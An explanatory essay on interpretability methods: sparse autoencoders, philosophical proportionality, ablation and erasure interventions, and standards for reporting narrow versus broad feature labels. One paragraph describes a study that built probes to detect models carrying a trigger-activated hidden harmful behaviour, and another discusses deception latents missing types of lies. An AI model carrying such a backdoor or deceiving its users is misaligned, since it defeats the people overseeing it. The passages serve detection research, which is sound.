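The researchers built both conditions into a new autoencoder, Tree SAE. It assigns each child latent to a parent and lets the child fire only if the parent does. Each level must also improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. During training, the autoencoder moves inactive child latents to parents that need more of them. Perfect coverage therefore results from the autoencoder's design and is not evidence about the model.

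On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE avoided absorption and splitting about as well as a nested autoencoder, and more of its pairs met both conditions. That advantage is unsurprising, because the researchers developed the second condition and trained Tree SAE to meet it. Even so, some of its pairs failed the second condition, and many of its latents never fired.

### What a gap means for a feature claim

A latent that fires on every animal except dogs could reflect a real category in the model, or it could result from absorption. A researcher can test for absorption by removing any part of the animal direction found in the dog latent's direction. If the model represents dogs as animals and the autoencoder has absorbed that information, the dog latent should contain such a part, and removing it should affect the model's answers about dogs as animals, as it did for "short" and the letter S. The animal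 latent's encoder should also contain a negative dog component that its decoder lacks, although Chanin and colleagues warn that other causes might produce this asymmetry.

The same reasoning applies if the autoencoder has no animal latent. If the latent for each kind of animal has absorbed the animal direction, the directions of the dog and cat latents will overlap. Word co-occurrence can also produce such an overlap, so the overlap is a reason to look further for a class direction but doesn't prove that the model uses one.

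A probe on the original activations avoids the autoencoder's faults, but it may succeed by adding up signals for the individual kinds within the class, so it still needs to be tested on a kind left out of its training. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) is similarly cautious about failures to recover features, treating them as a measure of the gap between what sparse coding could recover in principle and what autoencoders recover in practice.

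A narrow latent also does not show that the model stores a combination as one thing. Bussmann and colleagues note that autoencoders may merge independent features such as "red" and "triangle" into a single latent, because training favors one active latent over two. A latent for "female athlete" could form this way even if the model stores the two parts separately.

These faults matter most when someone uses a latent as a detector. Chanin and colleagues warn against assuming that a latent fully tracks a behaviour such as deception. A "deception" latent might miss a common type of lie because that type has its own latent. A test on mixed lies could hide this if that type were rare in the test set, so researchers should measure recall for each type separately.

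## How can interventions show which level the model uses?

Recall for each kind shows when a unit fires, but not how the model uses that activity. To find out, researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. The reasoning behind these interventions predates language models. Sophie, the pigeon that pecks at anything red, sees a scarlet patch and pecks. Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that the patch's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he also made the stronger claim that in this case the red caused the peck and the scarlet did not.

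### Causes in proportion to their effects

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo says a cause should be both required for its effect and enough for it. He makes this precise by testing whether one candidate cause screens off another. A candidate *x* screens off *y* if the effect would still have occurred had *x* happened without *y*. Suppose Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at anything red, pecks at a scarlet patch. Red screens off scarlet, because she would also have pecked at a crimson patch. Being coloured does not screen off being red, because she would have ignored a blue patch. So "scarlet" is too specific, "coloured" is too general, and "red" is proportional to the peck. Another pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet, so in her case red does not screen off scarlet, and scarlet is the better cause.

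The same test applies to a language model, and the right level for a given text depends on the question. Suppose a text is about a dog, and the model answers "yes" to "Is it alive?" It would have given the same answer about a cat, so "animal" screens off "dog". But if the question is "What sound does it make?", replacing the dog with a cat changes the answer from "bark" to "meow", so "dog" is the proportionate cause.

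Crane (2007), in *Causation and determinable properties*, argues that this reasoning leads to a puzzle. He imagines a bull that charges at a scarlet cape. If the cape had not been red, the bull would have stayed calm. If it had merely not been scarlet, it would have been another shade of red and the bull would still have charged. This suggests that the cause is the cape's being red, not its being scarlet. But a man who is exactly 185 centimetres tall is also over 150 centimetres tall, and his exact height makes both descriptions true. If causes are whatever makes such descriptions true, only his exact height can have effects, and only the exact shade of the cape can enrage the bull.

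Crane prefers to deny that general properties are causes. He accepts that the bull charged because the cape was red, but compares this with saying that a conductor stopped because someone coughed. A particular person coughed, but "someone" doesn't specify who. Similarly, calling the cape red means that it had some shade within a range. Crane doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive, since a philosopher could instead reject his view of properties.

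Wilson (2009), in *Determination, realization and mental causation*, allows both levels to be causes. She suggests that red and scarlet could each make a distinctive contribution to the same peck, for example by belonging to different systems of laws that both cover it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on her account scarlet has every causal power that red has, plus some of its own, so the two properties don't compete.

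Other critics object to proportionality itself. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her or tickled her chin, so the most proportionate cause would seem to be "a red target, or food, or tickling, …". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reviews this problem and a less contrived one: any lethal poison would have killed Socrates, yet it seems true that hemlock did. The review credits Yablo with the reply that proportionality should be weighed against how natural a property is. Another reply is to treat proportionality as advice about explaining things. Schroer, in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, cites Brian McLaughlin for the view that it is only a pragmatic constraint of this sort.

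McDonald summarises an objection by Laura Franklin-Hall that matters more for experiments. In accounts that use causal models, a researcher can satisfy proportionality too easily by choosing which values a variable can take. If the colour variable could only be scarlet or blue, "scarlet" would fit Sophie's pecking as well as "red" does. An experiment that only replaced dogs with teapots would have the same fault, because "dog" and "animal" would predict the same answers.

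Part of the philosophical dispute can be tested in a neural network. Nobody can remove the scarlet from a patch and leave it red but no particular shade. But a model might represent "animal" in one component and "dog" in another, so a researcher could change either one alone. Or it might represent only specific kinds, such as "dog", and "animal" would just be a true description of whichever kind is present, which would fit Crane's picture.

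### Ablation, erasure and interchange

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the model on an input, sets a unit to zero or to its average value, lets the later layers finish, and compares the output with the original.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used ablation to compare the latents that contribute to a toxicity probe's score with those that contribute to the next token in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers traced both sets for each prompt. The latents came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs what part of a layer computes. When the researchers removed the latents that contributed only to the probe, its average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the most likely next token did not change for any prompt. When they removed the latents that contributed only to the next token, that token changed for every prompt, while the probe's average score fell only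 to 101.8.

The toxicity probe was therefore using information that had little to do with the next token. Part of this contrast is built in, because the researchers sorted the latents by the same kind of contribution that the ablation measures. The test also covers only one token, so it can't rule out an effect on later text. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only latents lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token for 25 per cent of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, the same removal left the score practically unchanged.

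Concept erasure removes a property rather than a unit. Each round of iterative nullspace projection, the method that Harding criticised, subtracts the part of the activations that lies along a probe's weights *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

According to Barez and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues turned this into a test called amnesic probing in 2021 by letting the model continue from the result and measuring how its behaviour changed.

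Chanin and colleagues used a similar projection in their experiment on the word "short". It showed that the model's answer depended on the broader property of starting with S, even though a narrow latent carried that property.

An interchange intervention copies a property from one input to another. The researcher runs the model on a first text and records its activations *h*₁, then runs it on a second text with activations *h*₂. Let *P* be the projection onto the directions that are supposed to carry the property. The second run continues from

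*h*₂ + *P*(*h*₁ − *h*₂),

which has the first text's value for the property and the second text's value for everything at right angles to it. If the output shifts towards what the first text would have produced, the model can use the transplanted information. Erasure tests whether the output requires the information, and interchange tests whether the information is enough, which are roughly the two halves of Yablo's condition. Sakata and colleagues' edits to parent categories belong to the same family, although they added and subtracted directions instead of copying activations.

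Causal abstraction turns such swaps into a test of a whole hypothesis. The researcher first draws a small diagram of the supposed computation, such as

kind → class → "Is it alive?",

and matches each variable with a part of the network. The researcher then swaps that part between many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's answer agrees with the diagram's. A high score supports the diagram, but only if the matching is simple. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of interest. A flexible mapping can evidently do the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network, much as a flexible probe can.

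Researchers also use interventions to compare methods for finding directions. Barez and colleagues list three benchmarks for this: RAVEL from 2024, and MIB and AxBench from 2025. Researchers who use these benchmarks still have to decide whether a particular direction stands for the narrow category or its broader class.

### Two questions about a dog

A constructed example illustrates how interventions could show which level the model uses. A researcher gives the model texts about dogs, cats, birds, fish or inanimate objects such as teapots. After each text, the researcher asks "Is it alive?", which requires only the class, and "What sound does it make?", which requires the kind.

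At some layer, the model has a unit for each kind that equals 1 when the text is about that kind and 0 otherwise. The answer about sound goes with the largest of these units. There are three hypotheses about the other answer:

- Shared class: there is also an animal unit, which equals 1 for every animal, and "Is it alive?" depends on it alone.
- Union of kinds: there is no animal unit, and "Is it alive?" depends on the sum of the kind units.
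- Both: "Is it alive?" depends on the animal unit plus the sum of the kind units.

Each model answers "yes" if its total is above 0.5. The three models behave identically on every text, so a researcher can't tell them apart by ordinary testing. The table shows what happens when the researcher intervenes on a text about a dog.

| Intervention | Question | Shared class | Union of kinds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
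| Swap the dog unit's value with the cat unit's | Alive? | yes | yes | yes |
| | Sound? | "meow" | "meow" | "meow" |
| Switch off the animal unit, if there is one | Alive? | no | yes | yes |
| | Sound? | "bark" | "bark" | "bark" |
| Switch off all the kind units | Alive? | yes | no | yes |
| | Sound? | none | none | none |

Swapping the kind inside the model confirms that the answer about the animal's sound depends on the kind and the answer about being alive doesn't. But replacing "dog" with "cat" in the text would show the same thing, and all three hypotheses predict this result. Their predictions differ only when the researcher removes something. If the model has a shared class, switching off the animal unit should spoil the answer about being alive and leave the answer about the sound intact. If the model has only a union, switching off the kind units should spoil the answer about being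 alive.

In the third model, neither removal alone changes the answer to "Is it alive?", because the remaining signal is enough. A researcher who tried only one removal might conclude that the model doesn't use the removed signal. Barez and colleagues warn that redundancy can hide a real dependence. Removing both signals at once would reveal the dependence, because the answer would change to "no".

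The questions also need near negatives, because a unit that represents living things would pass every test in the table. For example, the researcher could add texts about plants and ask "Does it eat?"

### A class direction made of kinds

The table assumes the researcher knows where the animal unit is. In practice, researchers estimate a class direction from examples, and the estimate may be a sum of the directions for individual kinds of animal, affecting the output only through those directions.

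Suppose the researcher subtracts the average activations for objects from the average for all four kinds of animal. In the union model, the difference is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Projecting it out of a dog text leaves (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The sum is now 0, so the model classifies the dog as not alive. The dog unit is still the largest, so the sound is still "bark". The union model has no shared class, but these answers match the table's predictions for a model that has one.

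The other two models give the same pair of answers. Projecting out their class directions sets both the animal unit and the sum of the kind units to 0. More generally, an erasure that prevents linear probes from detecting "animal" should also disable any linear readout of "animal" inside the model, whether that readout uses one unit or adds up several. Thorough amnesic probing can therefore show that an answer relies on class information, but not how the model represents that information.

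Holding out one kind, as in the held-out-kind test, makes the intervention more informative. The researcher estimates the direction from dogs, cats and birds, then removes it from a text about fish. In the union model, the direction has no fish component, so removing it has no effect. In the shared-class model, the animal unit falls from 1 to ¼ and the answer becomes "no". The "both" model loses the same proportion of its signal, so this test still doesn't distinguish it from the shared-class model.

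Texts that mention an animal without saying which kind, such as "Something alive had got into the shed and was eating the grain," might give a better estimate of the class part. If the model has an animal unit, that unit should be on for these texts and the kind units should be off. If the model has only kind units, it might use another unit for unidentified animals, which would be off for texts about dogs. The table lists the total that the answer to "Is it alive?" depends on, before and after each removal.

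| Direction estimated from | Removed from | Shared class | Union of kinds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | Dog text | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Dogs, cats and birds | Fish text | 1 → 0.25 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 0.5 |
| Unidentified animals | Dog text | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |

Only the last row gives a different result for each hypothesis. Results from a real model would be less clear. The model might represent the animal in the shed as a rat, or have a unit that responds to vague descriptions of any sort. The researcher would need to test several wordings, and should check that the estimated direction doesn't also respond to an unidentified object in the shed.

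### What else an erasure removes

Harding's objection, that erasing one property can change others, also applies to incidental properties of the texts. Suppose most of the animal texts are set outdoors and most of the object texts are set in kitchens. A probe for "animal" would probably pick up some of the difference in setting, and erasing what it found would weaken the model's information about both. Losing information about the setting might then have caused a wrong answer to "Is it alive?" The researcher could add a question that depends only on the setting, such as "Is anyone indoors?", and reject any erasure that makes the model's answers to it worse. Removing a random direction of similar strength would show how much harm comes from disturbing the activations at all. Collecting texts about dogs in kitchens and teapots on lawns would be better still, because the probe would then be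 less likely to pick up the setting.

Erasure can also remove too little. A non-linear readout could still recover "animal" from (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼), since no text about an object has that representation. If a model with such a readout kept answering "yes", the researcher might wrongly conclude that it didn't need information about the class.

### Directions that the model doesn't use

The toxicity result shows that a probe can read information that doesn't affect the next token. A probe for "animal" might succeed even if the model's answers all depend on its representations of particular kinds of animal. Similarly, the general truth direction detected true statements well, but steering with it moved the model's answers slightly the wrong way.

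Whether it matters that the model uses the direction a probe finds depends on the claim. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. They built it using only pairs of exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The resulting direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The detector works as an alarm whether or not the model uses that direction, but showing that the model represents danger and acts on it would require an intervention.

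A successful intervention can also mislead. Barez and colleagues, citing Makelov and colleagues, describe how changing the activations may produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a researcher adds a large "animal" vector while the model processes a text about a teapot, and the output then describes the teapot as alive. This shows that the model can respond to that vector, but not that it relies on the same direction when it processes a text about a dog. Interchange is somewhat safer because both halves of the patched state come from real inputs, though the model may never produce that combination by itself.

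The result also depends on where the researcher intervenes. Suppose a model identifies the dog by layer 5, computes from this that it is an animal by layer 10, and answers "Is it alive?" from the class alone. Switching off the kind units at layer 5 prevents the model from computing the class, so the answer becomes "no", as in the union model. Switching them off at layer 12 leaves the answer at "yes", as in the shared-class model. The same diagram, from kind to class to answer, is correct in both cases, and a researcher would need to intervene at several layers to find it.

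## How should a narrow or a broad finding be reported?

If one researcher intervened on that model at layer 5 and another at layer 12, they could publish conflicting conclusions even though both ran their experiments correctly. Stating the layer would resolve the conflict, but each researcher would still have to choose a label for the finding, and there are at least three reasonable policies for choosing it.

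### Choosing the label

Reporting the narrowest description that the data support looks like the most cautious policy, but it can mislabel a unit that responds to a broader class. The policy fits Dretske's view that a signal's digital content is the most specific information it carries, and it stops a researcher who has tested only dogs from announcing an animal unit. On the 700 texts without cats, birds or fish, it correctly labels the dog unit D "dog", but it gives the animal unit A the same label. Someone who then switched off A to stop a model from discussing dogs might spoil its answers about every other animal too. The policy also has no natural stopping point. If all the dog texts happened to be about spaniels, the narrowest description would be "spaniel".

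A researcher could instead report the level, narrow or broad, that matches how the model uses the feature, as proportionality recommends. That level best predicts what an intervention will do. But the right level can change with the question, so a label chosen by asking only "Is it alive?" would mislead readers interested in the sound the animal makes. This policy also provides no label when an intervention has no effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a failed test of use supports only the conclusion "not established" for the pathway it covers, never that the model has no access to the information.

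The remaining option is to report both levels, with separate evidence for each. For D on the thousand texts, the researcher would report a recall of 1 for "dog" and 0.25 for "animal", and readers could see which label to trust. This becomes misleading when researchers count evidence for one level towards the other. Each of D's 100 firings is correct under both labels, so a paper about a "dog/animal feature" could present them as support for both, and readers would probably remember the more impressive label. Most units also have more than two candidate levels, and reporting scores for all of "spaniel", "dog", "mammal", "animal" and "living thing" could make the finding hard to see.

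Reporting both levels is the best default, but the broader label should appear in a title or abstract only if the unit has passed tests on kinds left out of its training. Comparing the chosen label with one narrower and one broader alternative is often enough. Claims that the model uses the feature need a separate sentence.

### A scale of claims

The table sets out four claims from weak to strong.

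| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The label can be decoded | A probe beats suitable baselines on new examples | Every other label that fits the same examples |
| The unit covers the tested kinds | High recall for each kind separately, and high precision | Whether the unit only adds up signals for those kinds |
| The unit extends to unseen kinds and rejects near negatives | High recall on kinds left out of training, and few firings on near negatives | Kinds that nobody tested, and whether the model uses the unit |
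| The model uses the unit at this level | Interventions that change answers about the class and spare answers about the kind | Other tasks, layers and pathways |

The same scale works for a narrow label if everything moves down a level. To defend the label "dog", a researcher would hold out some breeds and use wolves and cats as near negatives.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a different scale, based on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened on one particular input). The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines a request. If a layer's activations predict refusals, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model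 refuses, the researcher may claim that effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. On the top rung, the researcher takes one prompt that the model answered but should have refused, and works out which change would have made it refuse.

The first three claims in the table all belong on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. A researcher could report that "animal" was decodable from D without going beyond that rung, even though D misses three quarters of the animal texts. Researchers can overstate a finding through its verb, such as "predicts" or "uses", or through its noun, such as "dog" or "animal", and the ladder limits only the verb.

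Strong evidence of one kind doesn't make up for missing evidence of another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It concludes that researchers need matched interventions before they assign a head a meaning, even if the head matters for the model's behaviour, they can decode information from it, and they can reverse the effect of removing it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, a cue in the prompt changed the model's decisions, and researchers could locate and recover information about the cue inside the model. But they ran three tests of whether the model used that information, and none gave a positive result that held up against its control.

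### What a report should state

Besides the model, layer and dataset, researchers should report the following information so that readers can place a finding on the scale.

| Item | What readers need to know about an "animal" finding |
|---|---|
| Label and definition | Whether people, insects and toy dogs count as animals |
| Kinds tested and held out | Which animals the training data included, and which appeared only in the test |
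| Negatives | How many texts were about plants, kennels or other near negatives |
| Both error rates | How many animals the unit missed, by kind, and how many other texts it fired on |
| Intervention result | What the researchers changed, which answers changed, and which stayed the same |
| Rejected descriptions | Which narrower and broader labels the researchers tried, and how each scored |

If nobody has run an intervention, the report should say so. The category's definition matters because people describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants labelled concepts like those that explanation methods produce. Some rarely mentioned an action, writing labels such as "person on tracks", while others mentioned actions more often. Labels for three types of imprecise concept also contained about the same amount of information,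 so readers would not have been able to tell from a label's level of detail which type of imprecision was present.

Error rates should come with raw counts, so that readers can work out the precision for a different mix of texts.

### One finding at three strengths

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 12 of a model, using texts about dogs, cats and birds as positives and texts about inanimate objects as negatives. On new texts of the same sorts, the probe flags 98 of 100 about dogs, 96 of 100 about cats, 94 of 100 about birds and 12 of 600 about objects. Precision and recall are both 288/300, or 0.96. If the researcher stops here, the finding should read:

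> A linear probe on layer 12 separates texts about dogs, cats and birds from texts about objects (precision 0.96, recall 0.96). The tests included no other animals and no plants.

The researcher then tests the probe on 100 texts each about fish, plants, and equipment such as kennels and fishing rods. It flags 81 of the fish texts, 9 of the plant texts and 15 of the equipment texts. Adding these results to the earlier ones gives the following scores for five possible labels.

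| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| "dog, cat or bird" | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| "vertebrate" | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "animal" | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "living thing" | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

"Animal" beats the labels on either side of it, but it ties with "vertebrate" because every animal in the test has a backbone. Joshi and colleagues compare this sort of tie to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Texts about insects and worms would do the magnet's job here. Until the researcher has tested some, the finding should read:

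> The probe also flags 81 of 100 texts about fish, which were left out of its training data, and 24 of 200 texts about plants and animal equipment. "Animal" fits the results better than "dog" or "living thing", but "vertebrate" fits them equally well.

The counts matter in this version because precision depends on the mix of texts. In a collection with ten times as many texts about plants and equipment, precision for "animal" would fall to 369/621, or 0.59. The researcher could also add a 95 per cent confidence interval for the result on fish, roughly 0.72 to 0.87. That interval covers the uncertainty from testing only 100 fish texts, but it doesn't show how the probe would do on insects.

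Finally, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations for the 100 fish texts and asks the model "Does it eat?" The number of correct answers falls from 95 to 38. Removing any one of 20 random directions of similar strength leaves at least 91 correct. Answers to "Does it live in water?" hardly change, with 92 correct before the removal and 90 after it. The correct answer to both questions is "yes", so the removal has not just made the model say "no" more often. The finding can now include a claim about use:

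> When asked whether a fish eats, the model relies partly on a direction estimated from dogs, cats and birds. Removing that direction lowers its correct answers from 95 to 38 out of 100 but hardly affects its answers about where the fish lives.

The word "partly" is needed because 38 answers survive, perhaps through another pathway. The result counts against the simplest union of kinds, in which a direction estimated from other animals would have no effect on fish. But the direction could still represent "vertebrate", or an attribute that all these animals share, such as moving about. Reporting only that "the model has an animal feature" would omit these details.

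### Do published standards catch a wrong level?

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies. Researchers should compare the probe with a control task, use the simplest probe that works, test whether the model uses the property, report trends across layers, separate claims about encoding from claims about use, and check that results hold across random seeds and data splits.

All six are sensible, but a researcher could meet every one and still report D as an animal unit. Suppose the researcher has only the 700 texts, and the model has a unit for each kind of animal but none for animals in general. D predicts "animal" perfectly on every split of the texts, and a simple probe on D does better with the real labels than with random ones. Switching D off makes the model answer that a dog is not alive, so D also passes the test of whether the model uses it. None of the six requires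 the researcher to test D on a cat. The survey's wider framework for evaluating interpretability methods comes closer to requiring this, because it recommends checking probes under different distributions and searching for confounding factors.

That framework also includes a specificity score, which divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and control behaviours. In the constructed finding, correct answers fall by 57 points for "Does it eat?" and by 2 for "Does it live in water?", so specificity is 57/59, or 0.97. If the researcher adds "Is it alive?" as a control and finds a fall of 50 points, specificity drops to 57/109, or 0.52, even though a direction for "animal" should affect the answer to this question too. Researchers testing a broad class therefore need to decide in advance which questions depend on the class and leave those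 out of the controls.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter standard, in which researchers test their findings against random or altered networks, report uncertainty, state the scope of the claim, and list the alternatives that remain open. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

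The paper treats an explanation as the answer to a task with three parts: the questions it must answer, the explanations researchers will consider, and a measure of error. To label a unit, the questions would be the test texts, the explanations would be the candidate labels, and the error would be how often label and unit disagree. The best label is the one with the lowest expected error. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. A researcher with D and the 700 texts would therefore have to report both "dog" and "animal". The paper also points out that removing questions can never break a tie between perfect explanations, so leaving out the awkward cat texts cannot make a finding more definite.

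This protection works only if the rival label is on the list of candidates. A researcher who considered only "animal" and "vehicle" would find no tie. Under the paper's proposal, researchers may restrict the list, but they should report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption. The tests need not take much work, since 20 random comparisons are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05. The smallest possible value with 20 comparisons is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the 20 random directions in the constructed finding would give that value. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, so a researcher could publish a list of candidate animal units without all these tests, provided the wording stayed at the weakest level.

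The most useful requirement for choosing between a narrow and a broad claim comes from work on measuring social concepts in text. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) discuss measures built from embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent texts. They want researchers to define the concept, say what it includes and excludes, and collect clear and borderline examples before any modelling. A researcher who had written down that "animal" includes fish would notice if a test set had none.

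Li and colleagues propose five "validity cards", which cover whether a measure is stable, agrees with an independent measure, is distinct from nuisances such as topic and style, separates known groups, and predicts relevant outcomes. They coded 17 influential papers on social measures. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisances, and six did not seriously test this.

Li and colleagues' own example shows how hard that test can be. They scored short texts for gratitude in eight slightly different ways, and the versions agreed well, with a reliability of 0.85 out of 1. But a measure of topic based on word frequencies explained 78 per cent of the variance in the score. They treat topic as a nuisance, yet the highest-scoring texts included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", so the topic measure probably picked up the words that express gratitude. The kind of animal raises the same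 difficulty, because it determines whether a text is about an animal. Researchers who use these cards should therefore not count the kinds in a class as nuisances.

None of the three proposals includes a threshold for how well a probe must do on an unseen kind. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. Reporting a score such as "81 of 100" is therefore more useful than reporting that the probe passed.

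### When no human label fits

Using the table of labels means assuming that one of them is roughly right. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a model may have categories for which people have no word. They discuss a well-known neuron whose activity follows the sentiment of a text fairly well. They would call its category "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They argue that the ordinary word encourages researchers to see the human-like concepts they hope to find. They also think a useful new word must be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

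A unit may plausibly fit no familiar category, since Gurnee's team found neurons that fitted no standard grammatical one. A report can still describe such a unit in detail. Suppose one fires on 98 of 100 texts about dogs, 90 of 100 about wolves, 60 of 100 about foxes, 55 of 100 about toy dogs and 5 of 100 about cats. The label "dog" has a precision of only 0.32. "Canine", meaning the dog family, has a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. "Canines and toy dogs" raises precision to 0.98 but lowers recall to 0.76. None of these labels fits exactly, and the five counts describe the unit better than any single word would.

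Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but object that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. These drawbacks matter more in conversation than in a research paper, which has room for a table. A new name is also risky, because nobody can show that "canine_M" is the wrong label unless its inventor says what it covers. Researchers who coin a word should publish the counts by kind and predict how the unit will respond to something untested, such as hyenas or statues of dogs.

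A model may help describe an unfamiliar category. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained only that word's vector on answers with some property, such as being short or flattering. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the model's description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

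Across seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The model's long descriptions closed 83 per cent, and its best single synonyms closed 39 per cent. The descriptions were less reliable for some properties than for others. For the property of using the word "like" very often, the new word closed the whole gap but the description closed only 32 per cent, so the description missed most of the word's effect.

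A description can also work on models and still mislead people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also gave much shorter answers, but readers wouldn't guess that "lack" means "brief". The researchers chose the properties in advance and measured only the model's answers, so these experiments don't show that a model can describe a unit found by a probe. Researchers would still need to check any description of such a unit against the inputs on which the unit fires.
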